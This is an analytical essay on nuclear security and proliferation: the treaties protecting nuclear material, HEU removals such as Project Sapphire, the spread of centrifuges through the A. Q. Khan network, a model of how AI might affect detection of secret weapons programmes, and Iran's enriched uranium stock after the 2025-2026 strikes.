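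The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987, is binding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)* explains that the governments negotiating it considered domestic protection a national responsibility. Its standards therefore covered only civilian material in international transport. Members must protect these shipments and may not export or import material without assurances that it will be protected in transit. They must also help recover stolen material, make theft a crime, and prosecute or extradite suspects.

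After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments began to extend the treaty. An amendment adopted in July 2005 covers civilian material in use, storage and transport within a country, and adds sabotage of nuclear plants. Ratification by the required two-thirds of members took more than a decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security agreement to enter into force*, and the amendment took effect in May 2016. The original Convention has 163 member states. The IAEA reported that Mongolia became the 138th party to the amendment in April 2025.

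Reported thefts suggest that the early focus on transport was reasonable. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives figures from the IAEA's database, which lists 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. In the past decade, nearly 70% of the thefts happened during authorised transport. But the database covers every kind of radioactive material, including sources that hospitals and factories use, so these figures are weak evidence about the theft of plutonium or HEU.

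### Counting the material

Guards can stop a robbery, but somebody also has to notice if material disappears quietly. A plant checks for this by measuring what it holds at the start of a period, adding what arrives, subtracting what leaves, and measuring again at the end. Accountants call any difference between the expected and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". This difference is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment.

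That error matters most at large plants. If a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. A research reactor is much easier to account for because its fuel comes in separate pieces that an inspector can count. At large plants, operators and inspectors add seals, cameras and radiation detectors because accounting records alone cannot show whether anything is missing. The records also reveal a loss only after it has happened.

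### Replacing highly enriched uranium

Keeping highly enriched uranium (HEU) out of a site avoids the need to guard it there. From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied HEU for research reactors around the world, many of them on university campuses. In the early 1980s, the University of California, Los Angeles, asked regulators for kilograms of 93% enriched uranium, and a former weapon designer advised the regulators to refuse.

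Conversion means redesigning the fuel so that a reactor can run on low-enriched uranium, which is less than 20% U-235. Nobody can make a practical bomb from that without enriching it further. Many reactor operators doubted that the change would work. As late as 2006, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), specialists questioned whether high-performance reactors could manage without highly enriched uranium. Those doubts have largely proved unfounded, and new high-performance research reactors can meet their requirements with low-enriched fuel.

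The makers of molybdenum-99, an isotope that hospitals use in millions of diagnostic procedures a year, also switched away from HEU. Around 2000 they used 40 to 50 kg of it a year. In 2012 governments promised that the main producers would switch by 2015. The producers missed that deadline, but all the major ones have now switched, and the industry no longer uses HEU.

Despite progress in reducing the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU), China's newest fast reactor, which began trial operation in 2023, started up on HEU fuel from Russia. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent researchers, reports that Russia has contracted to supply HEU fuel for the reactor's first seven years.

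### Project Sapphire

Conversion does not remove HEU that a country already has. The most famous removal was from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, which had made HEU fuel for a Soviet submarine project. The fuel stayed there when the Soviet Union collapsed. Kassenova (2022) writes in *Project Sapphire* that the plant was nearly bankrupt, its staff had gone months without pay, and the uranium had little protection. It is unclear whether senior Russian officials remembered the uranium, since Soviet facilities kept no precise figures on how much nuclear material they held.

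Kazakhstan had decided against nuclear weapons and wanted to sell the uranium to a safe buyer. In September 1993 the plant's director quietly told Andy Weber, an American diplomat, about the uranium, but not how much there was. In December Weber received a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos". The US government then did nothing for a month. In February 1994 President Nursultan Nazarbayev agreed to let an American expert inspect the uranium, and Weber and an engineer from Oak Ridge collected samples the next month. Russia said the Americans could have the material.

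The National Security Archive (2014) has published the declassified record. A team of 31 Americans worked at the plant twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November 1994, and packed the uranium into 448 shipping containers. US military aircraft flew it to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, and trucks then took it to Oak Ridge.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* puts the final amount of uranium at 581 kg. At 90% enrichment, it contained about 523 kg of U-235. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as 25 kg of U-235, so this was about 21 significant quantities, close to Kassenova's figure of 20 bombs. FRONTLINE's *Project Sapphire* gives a figure of 25 Hiroshima-type bombs.

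The Energy Department then diluted the uranium for civilian use under IAEA safeguards, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*. Diluting 581 kg of 90% enriched uranium to 4%, a typical level for power reactors, takes about 15 tonnes of natural uranium and yields nearly 16 tonnes of fuel. The fuel still contains all the original U-235, but a thief would need an enrichment plant to recover it, just as a country without HEU would need one to produce it.

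The United States paid Kazakhstan in cash and in kind, including medical aid and equipment for guarding and counting the remaining material. The two countries have since removed or diluted another 210 kg of HEU. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that in 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same plant.

Sapphire succeeded because the owner wanted to get rid of the material and the former owner did not care. It could not have worked against a government that was keeping its uranium for a bomb.

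### How much has gone and how much is left

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, 25 countries have got rid of all their highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium over the past two decades, and 24 still have some. Other counts cover different periods and materials. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) lists 22 countries with material. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan* reported that, by an American tally, 28 countries and Taiwan were already free of HEU by the time Uzbekistan sent away its last stock.

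The number of countries on the list is a rough measure, because Venezuela, the latest addition, counts as much as a country with Ulba's stock would. In the spring of 2026, NNSA (2026) and its partners removed 13.5 kg of uranium from a Venezuelan research reactor that had shut down in 1991. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) notes that the uranium was in spent fuel and only just above 20% enriched. It contained less than 3 kg of U-235, about a ninth of a significant quantity, and a thief would have had to separate the uranium from radioactive waste and enrich it further to make a practical weapon.

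The NNSA says that since 1996 it has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries. The world's remaining stock is about 250 times as large. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives these estimates for early 2025, in tonnes.

| | HEU | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 1,240 | 570 |
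| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | About 8 | 165 |

The plutonium alone comes to about 71,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each. The breeder economy that worried Taylor never arrived, but Britain, France, Russia and Japan kept separating plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel, and together they own more than 300 tonnes of civilian plutonium.

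The largest reduction so far came from a commercial deal. In 1994 Russia and the United States signed a contract to turn HEU from Soviet warheads into fuel for American power plants. Over the next 20 years the deal used up about 500 tonnes, nearly 70 times as much as all the removals the NNSA lists. No effort on that scale is under way now. Russia stopped carrying out an agreement on disposing of surplus weapon plutonium in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025. The United States ended its own disposal programme in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry. France intends to reuse material from retired warheads in new ones, and India and Pakistan are still producing more weapon material.

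### Material that outsiders cannot check

Less than a tenth of the world's weapon-usable material is under any international safeguards or monitoring. Even that share includes 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has the right to monitor but probably no longer inspects. Most of the HEU belongs to nuclear-armed states' military programmes, and the Convention, even as amended, excludes military material.

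The tonnage exaggerates the danger of theft, because armies usually guard warheads better than universities guard reactors. But outsiders can't check this, and in the 1990s they had reason to doubt it. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister revealed that Russia had up to 1,200 tonnes of HEU, much more than American analysts had thought. The uranium at Ulba had been intended for submarines and was in storage, so the Convention as it then stood set no standard for protecting it.

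Governments have since become less open. China has not declared its civilian plutonium since reporting 40.9 kg for the end of 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arms, finds that nuclear-armed states in general are disclosing less about their arsenals.

Civilian material gets more attention, but the Convention doesn't provide for inspections of it either. The IAEA sends teams to review a country's physical protection only if its government asks. This is weaker than safeguards, under which inspectors come whether or not the government wants them to. The difference made some sense in 1980, when governments saw theft as a matter for their own police. It is harder to justify if Taylor was right, because a bomb made from plutonium stolen in one country could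 go off in another.

Guards and fences also do little to stop theft by employees, who have passes, know the routine, and may be able to take small amounts over a long period. Checking employees' trustworthiness and forbidding anyone to be alone with the material both help, but people's circumstances change after they are hired. In July 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported that staff at Russia's two weapon-design laboratories had gone unpaid for three months. It warned that theft was more likely when morale was low and workers had lost their jobs or pay.

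The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) still calls insider threats critical. It adds that Russia's war has put Ukrainian nuclear plants under threat from an army, a danger that the 1970s rules did not anticipate and that no plant's guards can hold off. Ukraine gave up its HEU more than a decade ago, so none was at risk at those sites.

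## The gas centrifuge and the A. Q. Khan network

Guards and inventories protect material that already exists, but a country that can enrich its own uranium doesn't need to steal any. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report warned in 1946 that enrichment plants might not always have to be so large or use so much electricity, and the gas centrifuge later made smaller, more efficient plants possible. The centrifuge is also the hardest nuclear case for the claim that material controls have done more than secrecy, because it was largely knowledge of how to enrich uranium that spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

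### A smaller enrichment plant

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast on its axis. Operators fill it with uranium hexafluoride gas. The spin pushes the slightly heavier molecules, which contain U-238, harder toward the wall, so the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in U-235. One machine enriches the gas only a little, so a plant links many of them in a cascade, in which each group passes its enriched gas on to the next.

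The large American plants of the 1940s and 1950s used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Each pass separates much less than a centrifuge does, so a diffusion plant needs far more stages and electricity. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT. According to Kemp, early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, but by the 1960s a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

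Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp explained in Physics Today (2008) that such a plant is hard to find because it looks like any other industrial building, uses little power and releases almost nothing into the air. Governments also can't simply ban centrifuges, because they are the cheapest way to enrich uranium for power reactors. A plant built to fuel one large reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for dozens of weapons a year, and its owner could begin switching to HEU production within days.

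### Secrecy after publication

Centrifuge research began openly in 1934, when Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first separated isotopes with a centrifuge. The Manhattan Project tried the method and dropped it because the machines kept breaking down. After the war, German and Austrian prisoners in the Soviet Union solved the main mechanical problems. One of them, Gernot Zippe, was released in 1956. From 1958 to 1960 he repeated the work from memory on an unclassified American project in Virginia, which brought the Soviet advance to the United States.

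By then West German and Dutch engineers were openly developing centrifuges to make reactor fuel. In 1954 Brazil had tried to buy three small centrifuges from a West German firm, but the Allied authorities still occupying West Germany blocked the sale at the urging of American officials. Burr (2015) found that Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later anyway, though a State Department expert considered them "slightly obsolete" by 1960.

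In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge for the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated how long different kinds of countries would need to produce HEU with centrifuges. It concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that the company revised the estimates in 1964.

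| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

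In 1964, Union Carbide estimated that knowing what the Americans had learned and kept secret would save a capable country two or three years. This was only an estimate on paper, and real programmes in poorer countries took much longer.

The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed informally in 1960 and 1961 to classify further centrifuge work. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that they could keep the secret but thought it "worth trying". British experts pointed out that a country could already use published research to build an inefficient centrifuge and make highly enriched uranium. Secrecy could therefore protect only more efficient machines. The commission's staff agreed and also wanted safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade.

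The negotiations also drew attention to the technology. Officials leaked details to the press, and in October 1960 the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. As in the *Progressive* case 19 years later, foreign governments learned where to look from an attempt to protect a secret.

### Khan and Pakistan's bomb

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands on centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. After India's nuclear test of May 1974, he copied centrifuge designs and took them home. Pakistan used them to build a secret plant at Kahuta, which produced the uranium for its first bombs.

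Secrecy had lasted less than 15 years, but besides the stolen designs, Khan and his associates needed equipment. They had to buy it abroad, using front companies and false declarations about who would use it. Many of the goods had ordinary industrial uses, which made the purchases hard to stop. In a dossier reviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the International Institute for Strategic Studies blames weak export controls and "the fatalism of Western suppliers". The National Security Archive calls the US effort to stop Pakistan half-hearted, because Washington had other Cold War priorities.

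Pakistan's case therefore shows that a poor country with stolen designs, foreign parts and a strong motive could make its own HEU, but not what strict export controls could have achieved. Pakistan remains the only country whose first bombs used uranium enriched in centrifuges.

### How Khan became a supplier

Khan set up his purchasing network in the 1970s to supply Pakistan. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how he and his partners later began selling to other governments. Iran received its first blueprints and parts in 1987. Khan approached Iraq in late 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected an American sting and asked for a sample first. Egypt is thought to have refused an offer. North Korea appears to have received designs, a few sample machines and a list of suppliers.

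Libya was the most ambitious customer. It ordered 10,000 centrifuges, enough for roughly ten weapons a year, along with supporting equipment and technical help. Each machine has about a hundred different components, so the network had to find about a million parts. Workshops in several countries made them, often without knowing what they were for, and shipped them through Dubai under false papers. A Malaysian factory made about 15% of the parts, and its owners seem not to have known about the network.

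Export controls were weak in several of these countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is voluntary, and each member enforces the rules through its own laws. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, found that Malaysia and South Africa had not implemented their controls adequately. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to adopt export controls and to make private trafficking a crime.

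American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. In October 2003 Western governments seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. Libya renounced its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a conditional pardon. He later said the government had forced him to confess.

### Bomb designs on paper and on computers

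Libya also handed over documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, which the network had supplied in late 2001 or early 2002. Albright and Hinderstein think Pakistan received the information from China in the early 1980s. The documents included handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapon experts.

Libya said it had done nothing with the documents. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) found no sign of weapon work, and its inspectors judged that Libya could not have designed or made the components. A government with no fissile material had little reason to start weapon work, so Libya's inaction is not evidence of how useful the documents would have been to someone with enough uranium for a bomb.

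The paper documents are now outside Libya under IAEA seal. But the agency also found that members of the network held more recent weapon information. Much of it was electronic, which made it easier to use and pass on.

Swiss prosecutors investigating an engineer, Friedrich Tinner, and his sons Marco and Urs for helping to supply Libya seized computer files that included detailed plans for a bomb. In November 2007, the government secretly ordered the files destroyed. There were about 900,000 of them on more than 80 drives, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed* reported the official explanation, that Switzerland was not allowed to keep such documents. The Institute says the files were destroyed because the Tinners had been working for the CIA and Washington wanted to prevent a trial.

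The Swiss government had trouble destroying the files even though it had custody of them. At the end of 2008 the federal prosecutor's office found copies in its own archive, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. When ministers planned to shred the weapon papers, police acting for a court seized a safe containing the key to them, DW reported. The government overruled the court and eventually destroyed these copies too. Investigators had also reportedly found an electronic weapon design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. Khan denied supplying the Tinners' plans.

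Diluting the uranium from Kazakhstan in the 1990s permanently removed it as a source of weapons material. When Switzerland destroyed its copies of the Khan network's designs, any copies held elsewhere remained, and nobody knows how many there are.

### Kemp's case against relying on export controls

The weapon designs fit the main claim well enough, since they spread and nobody has publicly linked them to a new nuclear state. Centrifuge designs are harder to reconcile with it. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. If he is right, denying countries technology can no longer be the main way to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

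Kemp studied the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen. The main finding was that 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Italy and Sweden both developed the technology independently, and neither built a weapon. Previously secret American and British studies had also judged that many countries could build a simple centrifuge.

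Kemp found that in the American programme, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and ran a small cascade within 15 months. The work did not require an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A small team elsewhere would probably take longer, though, because the Union Carbide team had Zippe's results and the resources of a large American company.

Kemp thinks the obstacle disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary machine tools and engineering became good enough to build centrifuges. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he named one remaining difficulty, which is knowing how to run a research programme. He thought this had held back Libya and possibly Iraq, but would stop few countries in future.

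### The countries that needed help

The countries that wanted a bomb were mostly not the ones that built centrifuges alone.

| Country | Main source of centrifuge know-how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Sweden | Their own research | No weapon |
| West Germany, Netherlands | Their own research, later shared through Urenco | Commercial plants, no weapon |
| Pakistan | Copied Urenco designs, with parts bought abroad | HEU for its first bombs |
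| Iraq | An old Urenco design and German engineers | Tested a machine, but had enriched no uranium with centrifuges by 1991 |
| Iran | Khan's network, from 1987 | First complete cascade in 2006 |
| Libya | A foreign expert, then Khan's network | No enriched uranium by 2003 |
| North Korea | Probably Khan's network | Showed American visitors a centrifuge plant in 2010 |

Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, Albright and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued more broadly that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone. If they are right, Sweden's success is irrelevant, because export controls work against the countries that are seeking nuclear weapons.

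But buying a machine doesn't prove that the buyer couldn't have made one. A government in a hurry would buy designs that its own engineers could work out in ten years. According to Burr, historians still disagree about whether Khan's sales gave Iran a meaningful head start. Iran took 19 years from the first delivery to run a complete cascade, far longer than Union Carbide's estimate for a non-industrial country. Its programme had grown to about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, and inspectors have been unable to verify its stock of enriched uranium since 2025.

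Libya is the clearest evidence that centrifuge knowledge can be useless to a country that lacks engineers. A foreign expert worked there from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. Khan offered his technology in January 1984, but a senior official thought it was too difficult for Libya's scientists and industry. Libya bought design information around 1990 and then felt it had overpaid. It received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997 but did not successfully test one until October 2000. When it moved the equipment in 2002 for security reasons, none of its small cascades was complete.

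The network itself had trouble filling the large order. Parts began arriving in large numbers in December 2002, but Libya never received the rotating ones, which are the hardest to make. A South African firm had tried to make them and failed. Libya also lacked enough uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into the centrifuges. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger but never learned to convert it into the gas, and it got only about two tonnes of the gas from the network. A country with good centrifuges still needs uranium and a plant to convert it, which gives other governments more chances to notice or intervene.

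Outside pressure also delayed Libya. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo over the bombing of airliners, which stopped Libya from carrying out its 1991 deal with Khan. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, and Libya didn't resume contact until 1995. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that with the network's continued help, Libya might have finished its plant in four or five years. The seizure of the *BBC China* was therefore still useful, even though the Khan network had by then been trading for decades.

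Kemp does not dispute that controls can cause delay. Jenkins notes that Kemp accepts that controls make a programme harder, because the country has to develop its own machines and solve its own problems, and that they can keep it from building the best machines. Kemp objects to treating that delay as a barrier. Bethe made a similar case for secrecy about the hydrogen bomb.

### Why newer programmes took longer

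Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that later nuclear weapons programmes were slower than earlier ones, which suggests that the bomb did not steadily become easier to build. All seven weapons projects that governments started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten they started between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those took about 17 years on average.

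| Project and starting year | Result | Years to result |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1974 | Bomb | 5 |
| Pakistan, 1972 | Bomb | 18 |
| North Korea, 1980 | Bomb | 29 |
| Syria, 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |
| South Korea, 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Iraq, 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Brazil, 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| Yugoslavia, 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Libya, 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| Iran, 1985 | Unresolved | 26 so far |

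Hymans blames management, arguing that scientists do this kind of work well when leaders respect their professional judgement, and that rulers in states with weak institutions tend to interfere. Hibbs (2013) summarises Hymans's account of Iraq in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*. Saddam Hussein's cousin Hussein Kamel took over the weapons project in 1987, switched it from an older enrichment method to centrifuges, and intimidated scientists with impossible deadlines. Iraq spent about a billion dollars on the project and did not get a bomb. In China, by contrast, Mao Zedong gave the bomb project high priority and let a gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, run it.

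Libya fits this account, since its government repeatedly reorganised the programme and told the IAEA that it had lost paperwork in the process. But bad management can't explain every failure in the table. South Korea gave up under American pressure, Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and the 1991 war ended Iraq's programme. The later projects also began after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and while suppliers were tightening their rules, so secrecy and export controls probably account for some of the extra years. Hymans considered the treaty, alliances and money and found them insufficient, but ten later cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly. He also warns that the lists of past weapons projects are unreliable.

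Hymans and Kemp both think organisation matters more than machinery, but Kemp expects bad organisation to stop only a few countries, while Hymans expects it to stop or slow most of those likely to try. Hymans better documents what such governments have managed to do. Kemp's warning is more relevant to capable countries such as Sweden, which export controls were not holding back.

The centrifuge therefore weakens the main claim without overturning it. Fissile material still limits who can build a bomb, but if a competent industrial country lacks it, the reason is now that the country has chosen not to enrich to weapon grade or fears being detected, rather than that enrichment is difficult.

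### Detection and restraint

IAEA safeguards are meant to detect a violation early enough for other governments to act. Centrifuges make this harder because a country can quickly convert a declared plant or hide another one. Wood and his colleagues thought finding a hidden plant from a distance was impractical unless inspectors already had some idea where to look.

The record on detection is mixed. Iran's centrifuge programme had been under way for more than 15 years when people outside government revealed it in August 2002. The IAEA had largely missed Iraq's programme before the 1991 war, and governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

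Enriched uranium leaves physical evidence that copied drawings do not. Once inspectors could examine equipment in Iran and Libya, they found traces of enriched uranium that neither country had declared making. Pakistan later supplied centrifuge parts for comparison, and the IAEA concluded that Libya's traces had come from abroad, as Libya had said.

Detection also matters only if a government has something to lose. Kemp told MIT News that most countries able to build a nuclear weapon have not built one. He credits the treaty, general disapproval of nuclear weapons, and these countries' ties with the United States. The rival explanation for the small number of nuclear states gives similar reasons, and centrifuges make that explanation more important. Kemp would put more effort into reducing the threats that make governments want a bomb and the prestige they expect from having one.

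Such restraint is less dependable than a shortage of material, because it can end when an alliance weakens or a government changes. Kemp singled out isolated states and those that believe their survival is at stake. Pakistan was such a state after India's 1974 test, and the export controls then in force were too weak to stop it.

### A model of the race to hide and to detect

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (*Risk Analysis*, September 2025), Allison and Herzog modelled what might happen if technology made secret programmes easier to hide. They worry that AI could replace some of the experts a programme needs, including those with tacit knowledge, and that better manufacturing tools could let countries make parts that export controls now restrict. But satellites, sensors and AI analysis would also improve detection.

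The model scores the ability to hide a secret programme, starting at 20, and the ability to detect one, starting at 50. The hiding score grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the supply of material. The detection score rises in steps, because governments tend to improve inspections only after a crisis. The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the difference between the scores and never falls below 10%.

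Allison and Herzog then assume that governments together start an average of 0.05 secret weapons attempts a year, or one every 20 years, as if ten technically advanced countries each had a 0.5% chance of trying in any year. In an "opportunistic" version, the rate can rise up to fourfold once hiding is far ahead of detection. The expected number of undetected attempts, R, is the attempt rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over ten years. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

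| Doubling time of hiding technology in its early growth | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early detection upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, opportunistic states | Large upgrades, opportunistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

These are the chances of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. Better detection helps a lot if the technology for hiding an attempt improves slowly, but hardly at all if it doubles every seven months and states do not become more tempted to try. In the fastest case, Allison and Herzog recommend limiting the technology itself, including AI model weights, and trying to reduce countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

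The model is meant to organise thinking, not to forecast, and its results depend heavily on the assumptions. Nearly all the risk comes from the years after hiding overtakes detection. In the slowest case with ordinary upgrades, that happens after about 6.3 years. Each year from then until year ten adds 0.05 attempts with a 90% chance of escape, which gives the published total of about 0.17. The large upgrades reduce this total almost to zero, but partly because the calculation stops at ten years. Under the same equations, hiding would overtake detection about four months after that cutoff.

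The starting scores also imply that detection is almost certain today, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 years that Iran's programme stayed out of public view. The seven-month doubling time comes from the general pace of AI progress, and nobody has shown that the ability to hide an enrichment plant improves at close to that rate.

The model also counts attempts rather than bombs, so Libya's programme would have counted as an undetected attempt for many years, although it never enriched any uranium.

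## Iran's unverified enriched uranium, 2025 to 2026

Unlike Libya, Iran learned to build and run its own centrifuges after buying from the Khan network, and by 2025 it had a large stock of uranium enriched to near weapon grade. Since then Israel and the United States have bombed its plants, and Israel has killed some of its scientists, but most of the uranium has probably survived. Because the attacks affected Iran's knowledge, plants and material unequally, the country is a current test of how much a bomb programme depends on each.

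### The stock on 13 June 2025

IAEA inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to its governing board, estimates how much enriched uranium Iran had that day. The table covers uranium stored as hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges. The last column multiplies each amount by its highest possible enrichment.

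| Enrichment | Uranium | U-235 content, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

The 60% enriched uranium contained about 265 kg of U-235. At 25 kg per significant quantity, that is enough for between ten and eleven bombs, before any losses in further enrichment and metalworking. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) gives the usual figure of ten weapons.

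The 5% uranium holds more U-235 in total, but the 60% uranium is far more useful to a bomb maker because it has so little U-238 left to remove. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, only 7 are U-235. An enrichment plant has to remove about 860 of the others to reach 5%, about 988 to reach 60%, and about 4 more to get from 60% to 90%, which is weapon grade. The work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed. *Dilution Is Not the Solution* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, estimates that producing low-enriched uranium takes roughly 70% of the effort needed to reach weapon grade. Even a small plant could quickly enrich 60% uranium the rest of the way.

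The inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, and they estimated those 8 kg from operating records. That amount contained less than 5 kg of U-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

But counting the uranium did not limit what Iran made. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has enriched uranium to 60%. In November 2024 the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran, and Iran retaliated by announcing it would quadruple its monthly output, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had feared something like this in 1946.

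### What the bombs could and could not undo

Israel bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. They also hit four plants at Isfahan that processed uranium or made fuel, a tunnel complex there, and an unfinished reactor at Khondab. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

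The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. FDD describes the Natanz strikes as an attempt to keep Iran away from buried uranium. Shafaq News reported in June that the IAEA's overall assessment of the programme had hardly changed after three months of war. This reveals little about the damage, because inspectors had seen almost none of the bombed sites before or after the strikes.

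Iran can rebuild plants if it still has the parts and the people. The IAEA has not seen the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges since February 2021, so it cannot say how many Iran has in storage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a possible place to start again.

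The damage to the uranium-processing plants may be harder to work around. FDD says Iran has no working plant that can make new uranium hexafluoride. If so, until it builds one, it can feed its centrifuges only whatever the bombing left of the nine tonnes it had in June 2025. Libya had the same shortage.

Israel says the 2025 attacks also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, such killings set a nuclear program back most when only a few people have a skill and they have not yet trained successors. That is more likely in weapon design than in enrichment, since Iran has run centrifuge cascades for about twenty years and must have trained many people to do it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the killings delayed Iran, because they do not know what the victims were working on or whom they had taught.

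Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association doubts that force can remove Iran's knowledge of enrichment. Davenport (2026) argues in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* that this knowledge is irreversible, and that Iran could quickly return to the threshold of a weapon even after dismantling every plant.

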